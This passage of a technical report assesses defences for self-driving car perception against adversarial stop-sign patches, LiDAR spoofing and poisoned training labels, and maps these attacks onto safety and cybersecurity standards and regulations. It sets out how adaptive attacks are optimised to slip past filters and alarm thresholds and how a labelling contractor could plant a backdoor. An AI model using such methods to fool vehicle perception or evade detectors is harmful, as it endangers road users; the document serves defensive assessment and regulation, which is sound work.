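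Adversarial training has the best results apart from the error of −43 metres, which Chen, Wang and colleagues interpret as a general loss of accuracy at long range. Their other results don't support this, because the same model's error at that distance was under 1.5 metres for each of the other three attacks. The figure could be a mistake, but if it is real, it is serious, because faint noise is the closest thing in these tests to ordinary driving. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the averages, so a value near zero doesn't prove that individual estimates were accurate.

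On stop signs, a simple gradient attack called FGSM cut the share of signs detected to 61%, and the RP₂ pattern cut it to 84%. Training on mixed attacks raised these rates to 95% and 89%, and diffusion raised them to 94% and 90%. Median blurring raised the rate under FGSM to 75% but did not help against RP₂. A detector trained only on RP₂ examples had an overall accuracy of 41% under FGSM, compared with 73% for the undefended detector. Adversarial training can therefore make a model worse against attacks unlike those it trained on. *Off the Rails* suggests a similar limit for planners. Training on varied images may have helped one model resist patches, but it remained highly vulnerable to direct pixel changes.

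These results probably overstate how well the defences work. Random noise made YOLOv8 miss 37% of signs, while Auto-PGD made it miss only 11%, which suggests that Auto-PGD was badly tuned for this detector. The team also reused attacks built against the undefended models, and tested on recorded images, which can't show how a car would respond. A few web searches found no 2026 test of these defences on OpenPilot or a similar product.

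### Filters that look for a patch

Other defences search the image for a patch and paint over it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such filters and two certified defences on images of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 31%. The three best filters raised it to about 76%.

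Of those three, NutNet and PAD differ greatly in speed. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a camera recording 10 frames a second but too slow for one recording 20. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. It was also less accurate on printed patches than in digital tests, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. In a car, that error could hide a pedestrian even when there is no attack.

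Filters learn what patches usually look like, so natural-looking ones can get past them. The fastest filter, SAC, improved precision by less than 0.2 percentage points against two kinds of natural-looking patch. Those patches also did less damage, leaving precision above 70% with no defence. Retraining on a wider range of patches helped even against unfamiliar ones, raising precision with SAC from 4% to 71% against one clothing pattern. The physical tests covered only 3 to 9 metres, so they are weak evidence for how the filters would perform on a car that must detect a pedestrian at 30 metres.

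### Certified protection against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *DetectorGuard* (2021) provided the first such proof for object detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended such proofs to many more objects.

ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of each line, and runs an ordinary detector on the part that remains. Unless a patch is very large, some of these partial images exclude it, so the attacker has no influence over them. ObjectSeeker adds any new objects it finds in the partial images to the detections from the full image.

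To certify an object, the tester takes a clean, labelled image and considers every position the patch could occupy. The object has a guarantee only if, for every position, at least one partial image excludes the patch and still lets the detector find the object.

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. With the YOLOR detector, the guarantee covered 41.5% of objects when the patch had to be far from them, but only 15.5% when it could be on the object, as a sticker on a sign would be. Accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point.

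Under ObjectSeeker's guarantee, any box that overlaps the object at all counts as a detection, so a certified pedestrian could still appear in the wrong place. ObjectSeeker never removes a detection, so it can't protect against false objects. With 30 lines, it produces at least 60 partial images, and a detector that takes 10 milliseconds for each would need at least 0.6 seconds unless it processed several at once. Zheng and colleagues say the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. In their test against one common attack, ObjectSeeker scored 69% and NutNet 87%, but NutNet has no guarantee against new attacks.

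DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of recovering the hidden object. In Xiang's comparison, it gave false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images. At 10 frames a second, even the lowest rate means a false alarm about every seven seconds.

Later work has eased some of these problems, mostly for models that label a whole image. *CertMask* (2025) offers a faster alternative to PatchCleanser, whose computing time grows with the square of the number of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that leading methods for certified attack detection can't certify one in four images from ImageNet, a standard test set. A car on the road has no clean, labelled copy of the scene, so it can't tell whether ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers the object ahead. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem by certifying images that may already contain a patch.

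### Agreement between sensors and over time

A consistency monitor looks for objects that one sensor detects and another doesn't. Yahia and colleagues propose one against their mirror attack, along with a thermal camera, which would record only background temperature where the false object seems to be. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) proposes a similar check against an attack that hides real objects. Black fabric absorbs the laser pulses and hides roadside features that the car uses to work out its position, but the fabric is still visible to a camera.

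Sensors also disagree without an attack. As Yahia and colleagues point out, a camera can miss a real obstacle in the dark while LiDAR detects it, and a simple monitor would discard the correct detection. The safer response is to keep the detection and slow down, but an attacker can then slow the car by creating false objects.

An attacker can also make the sensors agree. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR points, which made the fused system report a false object with high confidence. The paper reviews 48 attack studies and lists defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap.

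Some checks need only one sensor. Guesmi and Shafique describe a defence that uses shadows in the point cloud to find objects that the detector missed. The attack by Kobayashi and colleagues, which creates shadows without objects, would probably deceive it.

Checks over time look for changes that are too sudden to be real, and the camera-attack detector in *AD²* partly works this way. An attacker can make the change gradual to avoid detection. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied cars that share what they detect, and tested a defence that compares reported objects with the space known to be occupied. The defence caught 14% to 73% of attacks on single frames. The rate fell to between 5% and 13% when the attacker shifted the false position slightly in each frame, so that it stayed within the space the car had really occupied.

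A car can also compare its camera images with its own measured movement. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested this idea in closed loop on simulated robot arms. Under patch attacks, the arms completed 42% to 73% of their tasks with the defence and 0% to 7% without it. The check would probably be harder to apply in a car because other traffic moves independently, whereas a robot arm's surroundings barely move.

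### Remembering a sign, with and without a map

The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars makes a real sign harder to hide but prolongs the effect of a false one. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h briefly detects a false stop sign 50 metres ahead and starts braking at 3 m/s². The car will stop in the road if it remembers the sign, but will slow by only about 1 m/s before carrying on if its tracker drops the sign after six missed frames at 20 frames a second.

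The designer can require more detections before the car stores a sign. Suppose the car has five independent chances to detect a sign while it can still stop in time. A hiding attack lowers the detection rate for a real sign to 30% per chance, and a false sign is also detected 30% of the time. If one detection is enough, hiding works with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the false sign is accepted 83% of the time. If the car needs three detections, the figures become 84% and 16%. The two figures always add up to 100% because the car detects both signs at the same rate, so changing the threshold lowers one risk only by raising the other.

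If the car discards a sign whenever the camera stops detecting it, a hiding attack can make it discard a real one. The car therefore needs a second source, such as a map. The table assumes that the map lists 98% of real signs and no false ones, and that the camera detects an unaltered sign 95% of the time at each opportunity.

| Rule for obeying a sign | Hiding a real sign works | A false sign works | The car misses an unaltered sign that isn't on the map |
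|---|---|---|---|
| One detection, no map | 17% | 83% | Under 0.1% |
| Three detections, no map | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| One detection or a map entry | 0.3% | 83% | Under 0.1% |
| One detection and a map entry | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| A map entry, or three detections | 1.7% | 16% | 0.1% |

Requiring a map entry blocks every false sign, but the car then ignores temporary signs. The last rule is a better compromise because it obeys signs on the map and demands more evidence for the rest. But its 1.7% is an average, and hiding a sign that isn't on the map still works 84% of the time, so an attacker would choose a temporary sign. The rule also makes the car stop for signs removed since the last map update, and it lets anyone who can edit the map plant a false one.

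These calculations are illustrative, and real detections would be less independent. The check may also be missing from many driver-assistance systems. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 best-selling US car brands offered camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of those 13 they found no evidence that the system used a map or any other source.

Memory also changes how effective a perception defence has to be. If a filter has a 60% probability of defeating the attack at each of the five chances to detect a sign, independently of the others, the car detects a hidden sign at least once on 99% of approaches. But the same filter blocks a false sign all five times on only 8% of approaches.

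### Monitors that can overrule the planner

An independent monitor can limit what the car does when perception is wrong by braking, rejecting a path or blocking extreme commands. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several monitors on OpenPilot in closed-loop simulation, with the car approaching slower traffic at 50 mph. They inserted errors into either the distance to the lead vehicle or the steering path, rather than showing the camera a patch. The errors were the same size as those earlier patches had caused. Without protection, all 360 runs ended in an accident.

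| Protection | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Steering attack: accidents prevented | Both attacks: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, command limits, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
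| Learned backup controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident in the distance attack when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it relied on the attacked data. An assessor should therefore trace each monitor's inputs back to the sensor before counting it as a defence. Braking was much less effective against the steering attack because it can't keep a car in its lane.

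The 100% result depends on very early braking. At 50 mph, the simulated system braked at 90% of full force once the time to collision fell below 5.9 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 30 mph, that is a gap of about 53 metres, and most drivers would have no reason to brake hard at that distance. The study doesn't report how often the system would brake needlessly without an attack. A production system tuned to avoid false alarms would brake later and might prevent fewer accidents.

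Command limits block any request outside a fixed range, in this case acceleration above 2 m/s² or braking harder than 3.5 m/s². They would stop a false forecast from causing extreme braking, but they would also weaken braking when it is needed. From 50 km/h, a car needs 28 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s² and 16 metres at 6 m/s². Emergency braking therefore needs a way to bypass the limit, with its own sensor to confirm that the bypass is warranted.

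Monitors can also interfere with each other or with the driver. Under both attacks at once, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, and this fell to 52% when the command limits and emergency braking were added. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the braking system overriding the driver. But in their results, the driver and command limits without emergency braking prevented only 38%, so the limits or chance variation must account for part of the drop. The learned backup controller received clean sensor data and prevented nearly all forward collisions in the distance attack, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 66% of runs.

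### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops published attacks may fail as soon as someone designs an attack around it. Attackers can learn how it works by buying or renting the car, reading open-source code or hiring a former employee. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search. If *g* is the cleaning step, *f* the detector and *D* the alarm score, the attacker looks for a physical change *a* that solves

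maximise *J*(*f*(*g*(*x* ⊕ *a*))) over *a* in *A*, subject to *D*(*x* ⊕ *a*) < *θ*,

where *J* measures how close the output is to the desired error and *θ* is the alarm threshold. An attack that ignores *g* and *D* tests only whether the defence works by surprise.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, the fastest filter. PAD held up best and was relatively robust, but it took half a minute per image. Part of that robustness may come from complexity that made the attack hard to optimise, so a better search could still defeat PAD.

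Some defences appear robust only because they break the tester's search for an attack. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds pixel values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The search then stops, even though an attack may exist. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a standard remedy for some cleaning steps, which is to run the real defence when producing the output but calculate the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. For a random defence, the tester should average over many runs. The study also includes separate attacks on each part of a complicated defence, because attacking the whole system may miss the weakest part.

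Testers can check whether the attack itself is working. Allowing a larger patch should never make the best attack weaker, and an optimised attack should do more damage than random noise. If it doesn't, as happened with Auto-PGD on the stop signs, testers should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

### A test protocol

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources. Those criteria help narrow the choice, but they don't cover what the car does. The following tests measure the car's behaviour, and the team should set the pass marks before running them.

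| Test | What to run | What to record | Reject or redesign the defence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | The same drives with the defence on and off, including night, rain and distant objects | Misses and position errors at each distance; average and worst delay | The car detects objects too late to stop |
| Known attacks | Published hiding and false-object attacks, plus a plain patch of the same size | Change in each error, by distance | It helps only at distances that don't affect the plan |
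| Adaptive attacks | Attacks on the defence, the model and both together, with full knowledge | The most damaging result from any search | The attack regains most of its original effect |
| Closed-loop outcome | The worst cases through the real tracker, planner and monitors, with traffic behind | Collisions, missed stops, lane departures, peak braking and time stuck | It replaces one serious accident with another |
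| False alarms | Long ordinary drives without an attack | Alarms per hour, and the car's response to each | Needless hard braking exceeds the agreed limit |

The last two tests need far more data than most studies collect. If 60 closed-loop runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be almost 5% (at 95% confidence). To show that a monitor causes less than one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km, a team needs about 300,000 km with no such stops. Much of that distance can come from recorded drives, because the team can calculate when the monitor would have triggered. The team still has to simulate what happens after the car brakes.

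The team should repeat the adaptive attacks with newly optimised patterns after every update to the model, camera or defence. An old pattern may stop working because the model has changed, even if the defence is no stronger.

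## Meeting safety and cybersecurity standards

Before a self-driving car goes on sale or into service, its maker has to argue from test results that it is safe enough. Several standards guide that argument, each covering different causes of accidents. An attacker can deliberately mislead a model that has no fault in its software or hardware, and this is a borderline case for several of the standards. A team that applies each standard separately can therefore leave the attack out altogether.

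### One altered stop sign under six standards

An adversarial pattern stuck on a stop sign can make the ego vehicle's detector miss the sign. The vehicle then crosses the stop line, even though all its hardware and software work as designed.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a broken camera connection or a programming error that drops every tenth frame. It does not cover a system's nominal performance, so the altered sign is outside its scope. An attack that overloads the software may be within scope, because a module that misses its deadline has violated a timing requirement, whatever caused the delay.

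ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a specification or component isn't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses signs in low sun. Teams sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups. The scope clause of the 2022 edition excludes cybersecurity threats. A revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and its ISO entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, keeps this exclusion. The entry also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

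Whether ISO 21448 applies depends on intent, which a camera can't record. The standard applies if a shop's advertising sticker happens to hide a road sign from the detector, but not if an attacker puts up an identical sticker. Teams can still test ordinary stickers, dirt and graffiti under ISO 21448 and reuse the results in their security work, but they have no reason under that standard to test a pattern optimised against their own detector.

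ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, covers deliberate threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its process runs from assets and attack paths to cybersecurity goals, and ends in a cybersecurity case, the argument that those goals are met. Altering a sign does not tamper with the vehicle's systems, since the camera correctly records a real object. The standard therefore covers the altered sign only if the team lists correct sign recognition as an asset whose integrity needs protection. A team that lists only control units, networks and stored data could follow the process carefully and never consider the sign.

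ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A missed stop sign is an output insufficiency whatever the cause, and the scope clause neither includes nor excludes attackers. But the document leaves the hazard analysis to other standards, so attacks have to be analysed under those. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

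ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the safety of a complete automated driving system, including where safety and cybersecurity overlap. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), written before ISO/TS 5083 was published, lists the title of the specification's Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case must address security, among other topics, but UL 4600 leaves the security methods to other standards.

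| Standard | Edition | Does it cover the altered sign? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | No, because nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | 2022, under revision | Only if nobody meant to mislead the car |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Yes, if the team treats sign recognition as an asset |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024, due for revision | It covers the missed detection but doesn't mention the attacker |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Yes, as part of the safety of the whole system |
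| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Yes, as a topic for the safety case |

All six standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Simkin lists an annex on machine learning in ISO 21448, so *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* went too far in arguing that the older standards, including ISO 21448 and UL 4600, contain no specific guidelines for AI. However, none of them sets a minimum performance level for a detector under attack.

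### Rating the risk from the altered sign

The central method in ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A team identifies what could go wrong, rates the harm, works out how an attacker could cause it, and rates how feasible the attack would be. The team then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

For the altered sign, the asset is the correct recognition of stop signs. The damage scenario is that the ego vehicle enters the junction without stopping and another car hits it from the side. The standard has separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, each from negligible to severe. A side collision at normal road speed can kill, so the safety impact is severe.

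An annex to the standard includes a points system for rating attack feasibility, though companies may use another method. The system adds points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the vehicle required, the opportunity for access, and the equipment needed. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The ratings below are illustrative.

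| Factor | New pattern, one month's work | New pattern, six months' work | Copy of a pattern that works on this car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 0 (anyone) |
| Knowledge of the car | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **11** | **24** | **1** |
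| **Feasibility** | **High** | **Low** | **High** |
| **Risk, with severe impact** | **5** | **3** | **5** |

The first two columns differ only in the estimate of how long the work takes, and that difference moves the risk from 5 to 3. Few teams could defend either estimate without trying the attack themselves. As the third column shows, an expert may need six months to find a pattern that works, but anyone with a printer can use it once it is public. The team should therefore rate the copied attack as well as the original, and repeat the assessment whenever a pattern or a model leaks.

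An attack is feasible only if it can succeed, so being able to put up a sticker isn't enough. Most published patterns failed on the commercial cars described earlier, and a pattern that has no effect on the ego vehicle belongs in the test library rather than the third column. The team needs closed-loop results before it can complete the table.

Next, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Suppose it reduces the risk by making the car obey stop signs on its stored map even when the camera misses them. To defeat this at a mapped junction, the attacker must also change the map. That might take six months (17 points), an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7) and a difficult window of opportunity (10), for a total of 40. Attack feasibility falls to very low and the risk value to 2.

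At roadworks with a temporary sign that isn't on the map, the risk stays at 5. Slowing down at unmapped junctions could reduce the impact from severe to major, which would lower the risk to 4. The register therefore needs separate entries for mapped and unmapped signs.

Two additions to the standard were in preparation in late 2025. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a set of slides from an engineering consultancy, describes cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thorough the development work should be, and a measure for individual controls called TAF. The slides describe the existing requirements for verification and validation as "very high-level". The planned guidance on testing is informative only, so it won't require anyone to test how a system responds to an altered sign.

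### How the rating enters the safety argument

A risk value of 2 records a judgement and does not show that the car is safe, so the safety argument should include the reasons behind it. The team can link the two analyses by giving the TARA's damage scenario the same identifier as the matching hazard in the safety analysis. Otherwise, the safety team may set the altered sign aside as a cybersecurity threat while the cybersecurity team accepts it as a low risk, leaving it untested.

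The argument starts with a claim such as "the ego vehicle poses no unreasonable risk at junctions with stop signs". Three supporting claims deal with malfunctions, ordinary detection limits and deliberate interference. The following evidence could support the third claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mapped sign doesn't make the car miss the stop | 300 attacked approaches in closed loop with no violation, including attacks designed around the defence | A new pattern that works |
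| An attacker can't remove a sign from the map | Signed map files; attempted break-ins by an outside team | A breach, or a file that the car accepts without a signature |
| A missed temporary sign is unlikely to cause severe injury | Approach speeds from road logs; simulated side impacts | An update that raises approach speeds |
| The operator responds quickly to a working attack | Timed exercises | A fleet too large for the response team |

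With no violations in 300 runs, the true violation rate for the tested attacks and conditions is below about 1% (at 95% confidence). The result doesn't extend to an attack pattern nobody has tried. The argument should include this limit and the name of the person who must reopen the claim when new research appears.

ISO/PAS 8800 helps structure the model's part of the argument. ISO lists clauses on deriving AI safety requirements, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and approving a retrained model, as well as an annex with an example argument. The goal of stopping despite an altered sign can become a requirement that the detector stay below a maximum miss rate at each distance that matters for braking.

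### The same method for a poisoned dataset

Suppose a labelling contractor removes the labels from stop signs that carry one common sticker. The asset is now the integrity of the training data, but the damage scenario is the same, so the impact is again severe.

The contractor might need a month (4 points), moderate skill (3) and knowledge of the labelling rules (3). Unlimited access and ordinary equipment add no points. The total is 10, which gives high feasibility and a risk of 5.

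If two randomly assigned people label each image, and labellers can't find out which images the developer will check, the knowledge rating might rise to 7 and the opportunity rating to 10. That would bring the total to 24, which gives low feasibility and a risk of 3. In the safety argument, the developer would then cite the relabelling results and a comparison with a model trained without that contractor's data.

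The altered sign and the poisoned dataset both started with a risk of 5. However, the sign affects only one junction, while the backdoor from the poisoned dataset affects every car running the model, at any junction with the sticker. The example risk matrix has no entry for the number of cars affected, so the team should record it separately.

Standards cover this attack unevenly. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the dataset life cycle, from safety analysis through verification to maintenance, but it excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A large model that labels data for the car's own detector could fall under either exclusion. A team can still bring the labelling model into its assessment under the clause that calls for confidence in development tools.

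### Why a failure rate doesn't describe an attacker

Failure rates work well for random hardware faults. ISO 26262 recommends a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for its most demanding class of function. Engineers can estimate such a rate from past failures because worn components fail regardless of whether the vehicle is at a busy junction.

Let *q*(*c*) be the share of ordinary approaches that take place under condition *c*, and *f*(*c*) the probability that the car runs the stop sign under that condition. The ordinary failure rate per approach is the weighted average

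*q*(*c*₁)*f*(*c*₁) + *q*(*c*₂)*f*(*c*₂) + … + *q*(*c*ₙ)*f*(*c*ₙ).

A rare condition barely affects this average, even if the car always fails under it. But an attacker who can create such conditions can choose the one with the largest *f*(*c*), however rarely it occurs naturally.

Suppose an arrangement of stickers appears by chance on one stop sign approach in 10 million and makes the car run the sign 80% of the time. A fleet that makes a million approaches a day would run a sign for this reason about once every 12 days. If someone puts the same stickers on a sign that 200 of the fleet's cars pass each day, the fleet will run that sign about 160 times a day, roughly 2,000 times as often. The software hasn't changed, and the original estimate was correct for ordinary traffic.

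ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this mistake by rating how hard an attack is, not how often it happens. However, the ratings are ordered categories, so a risk of 4 isn't twice a risk of 2, and adding up the risk values of ten threats is meaningless. A team also can't combine a feasibility rating with a hardware failure rate to produce one figure for the whole car.

The team can instead assume that the attack has taken place and measure the probability of harm in that case. It can also limit how long the attack works. If ten cars an hour pass the altered sign, about eight of them will run it. An operator who learns of the problem and reroutes the fleet within 15 minutes reduces the expected total to two. Response time therefore belongs in the safety argument, although a fast response cannot protect the first car to arrive.

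### Cybersecurity and update rules in force

UN Regulations 155 and 156 are binding where countries apply them. Both require type approval, meaning an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a security company, Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system as well as approval for each vehicle type. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation, though they don't have to.

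Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in the annex. None of them mentions adversarial patterns or poisoned training data. The closest entry covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

The regulation still covers both attacks indirectly, because manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". The text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. A sticker that makes a car run a stop sign fits that definition. But the manufacturer first decides which risks are relevant, and an approval authority may not know enough about machine learning to challenge that decision.

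Regulation 156 covers software updates, including retrained models sent to cars already on the road. It requires manufacturers to follow a controlled process and check whether an update affects approved functions. This helps establish which model a car is running, but a correctly signed update can still contain a backdoor.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different international agreements. UN Regulation 185 uses type approval, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that will write the requirements into their own law, including those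 where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither version was binding on its own in December 2026. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP the rules should enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The global version binds manufacturers only after a country adopts it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, describes the regulations as relying more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, quotes the draft's benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver" and asks how anyone would measure it. The benchmark could still help an assessor fail a car that is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A careful human would stop at a stop sign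 with a few odd stickers on it, so a car that doesn't stop fails the comparison, whether or not anyone meant to deceive it.

The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and road testing, but doesn't mention adversarial inputs or training-data integrity. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156 on cybersecurity. A manufacturer will probably have to use its own threat analysis to address altered signs in its safety case.

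### The EU AI Act, the United States and China

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. But Article 2 exempts AI covered by EU vehicle-approval law from nearly all of the Act. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until the Commission does so, carmakers have no direct duty under Article 15 to defend their perception systems against adversarial patterns.

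A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same attacks for high-risk systems. A carmaker could use it voluntarily as a checklist for its threat analysis.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and can act after the cars are on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of those standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones. None of those 81 standards includes a test of a perception model under attack. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, LiDAR spoofing and false positives in machine-learning models.

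NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so notifies WP.29 in writing. The June vote therefore imposed no new duty on US robotaxi companies.

Federal regulators require crash reports for automated and Level 2 systems. Consumer Reports wants the reports to show whether the car was outside its permitted conditions, whether a system failed, and whether remote staff were involved. Its list doesn't include suspected tampering with signs or sensors. Without a field for tampering, investigators could record an attack as an ordinary perception error.

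China's binding vehicle-cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Its main technical requirements are grouped under external connections, communications, software updates and data, with no separate heading for adversarial inputs or training-data integrity.

In June 2026, China was preparing a separate mandatory standard for automated driving. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that drafting had finished and the standard was going through approval. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), published the same day, reported only that the ministry was speeding up work on such standards, which will set detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. An assessor working in China should check whether the final text has since come out and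 whether its standard test scenarios include altered signs.

| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | Names adversarial inputs or training-data integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | No, but covers "any other relevant risk" |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, where countries apply it | No |
| UN Regulation 185 | No, expected in force in January 2027 | Not in the published summaries |
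| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Only once a country adopts it | Not in the published summaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes as law, but not directly for vehicles | Both |
| US federal vehicle standards | Yes | No, though voluntary guidance mentions altered signs |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | Yes, for new vehicle types | Not among its main headings |
| China's automated-driving standard | Not as of June 2026 | Final text not yet issued in June 2026 |

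### Whether vehicle rules should name these attacks

A UN working group on AI in vehicles is discussing whether to name adversarial and data-poisoning threats. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its draft guidance lists risks at five stages of an AI system's life, including data management, and in June 2026 France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the list. The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, which will be non-binding. Changes to the automated-driving regulations will take longer, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

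Supporters of dedicated requirements can cite the proposal that led to the working group. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it stated that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. Without one, two competent teams can rate the risk of the altered-sign attack at 3 and 5, and a third can leave the attack out because nobody listed sign recognition as an asset, yet all three could hold valid certificates. Consumer Reports raises a related concern in the United States, that without independent review a safety case could become a manufacturer's unchecked statement about its own product.

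The case for keeping the existing rules is that they already cover any relevant threat, whereas detailed technical rules quickly become outdated. Most of the commercial cars tested in 2024 would have met a requirement to resist the stop-sign patterns of 2018, but that would have revealed little about their resistance to newer attacks. A fixed test could even do harm, because manufacturers would train on the listed patterns, and a detector trained on one kind of attack can become worse against another. There is also little public evidence that anyone has used these patterns against cars on real roads, while needless braking and blocked robotaxis are already causing problems.

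That is a good argument against prescribing particular patterns, but a weaker one against naming the threats. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to consider everything in Annex 5, so adding entries for objects altered to mislead perception and for corrupted training data would keep teams from overlooking either. The entries would not set a method or a pass mark. The annex is also open to change. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed additions to cover attacks that reach a car through the company operating it, which the existing supplier rules miss.

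Even if the law named the threats, the approval authority would still have to judge the manufacturer's response to them. To do this, it needs staff or outside specialists who can design attacks to bypass the defence, as well as access to the model and a sample of its training data. A manufacturer can offer this access before the law changes.
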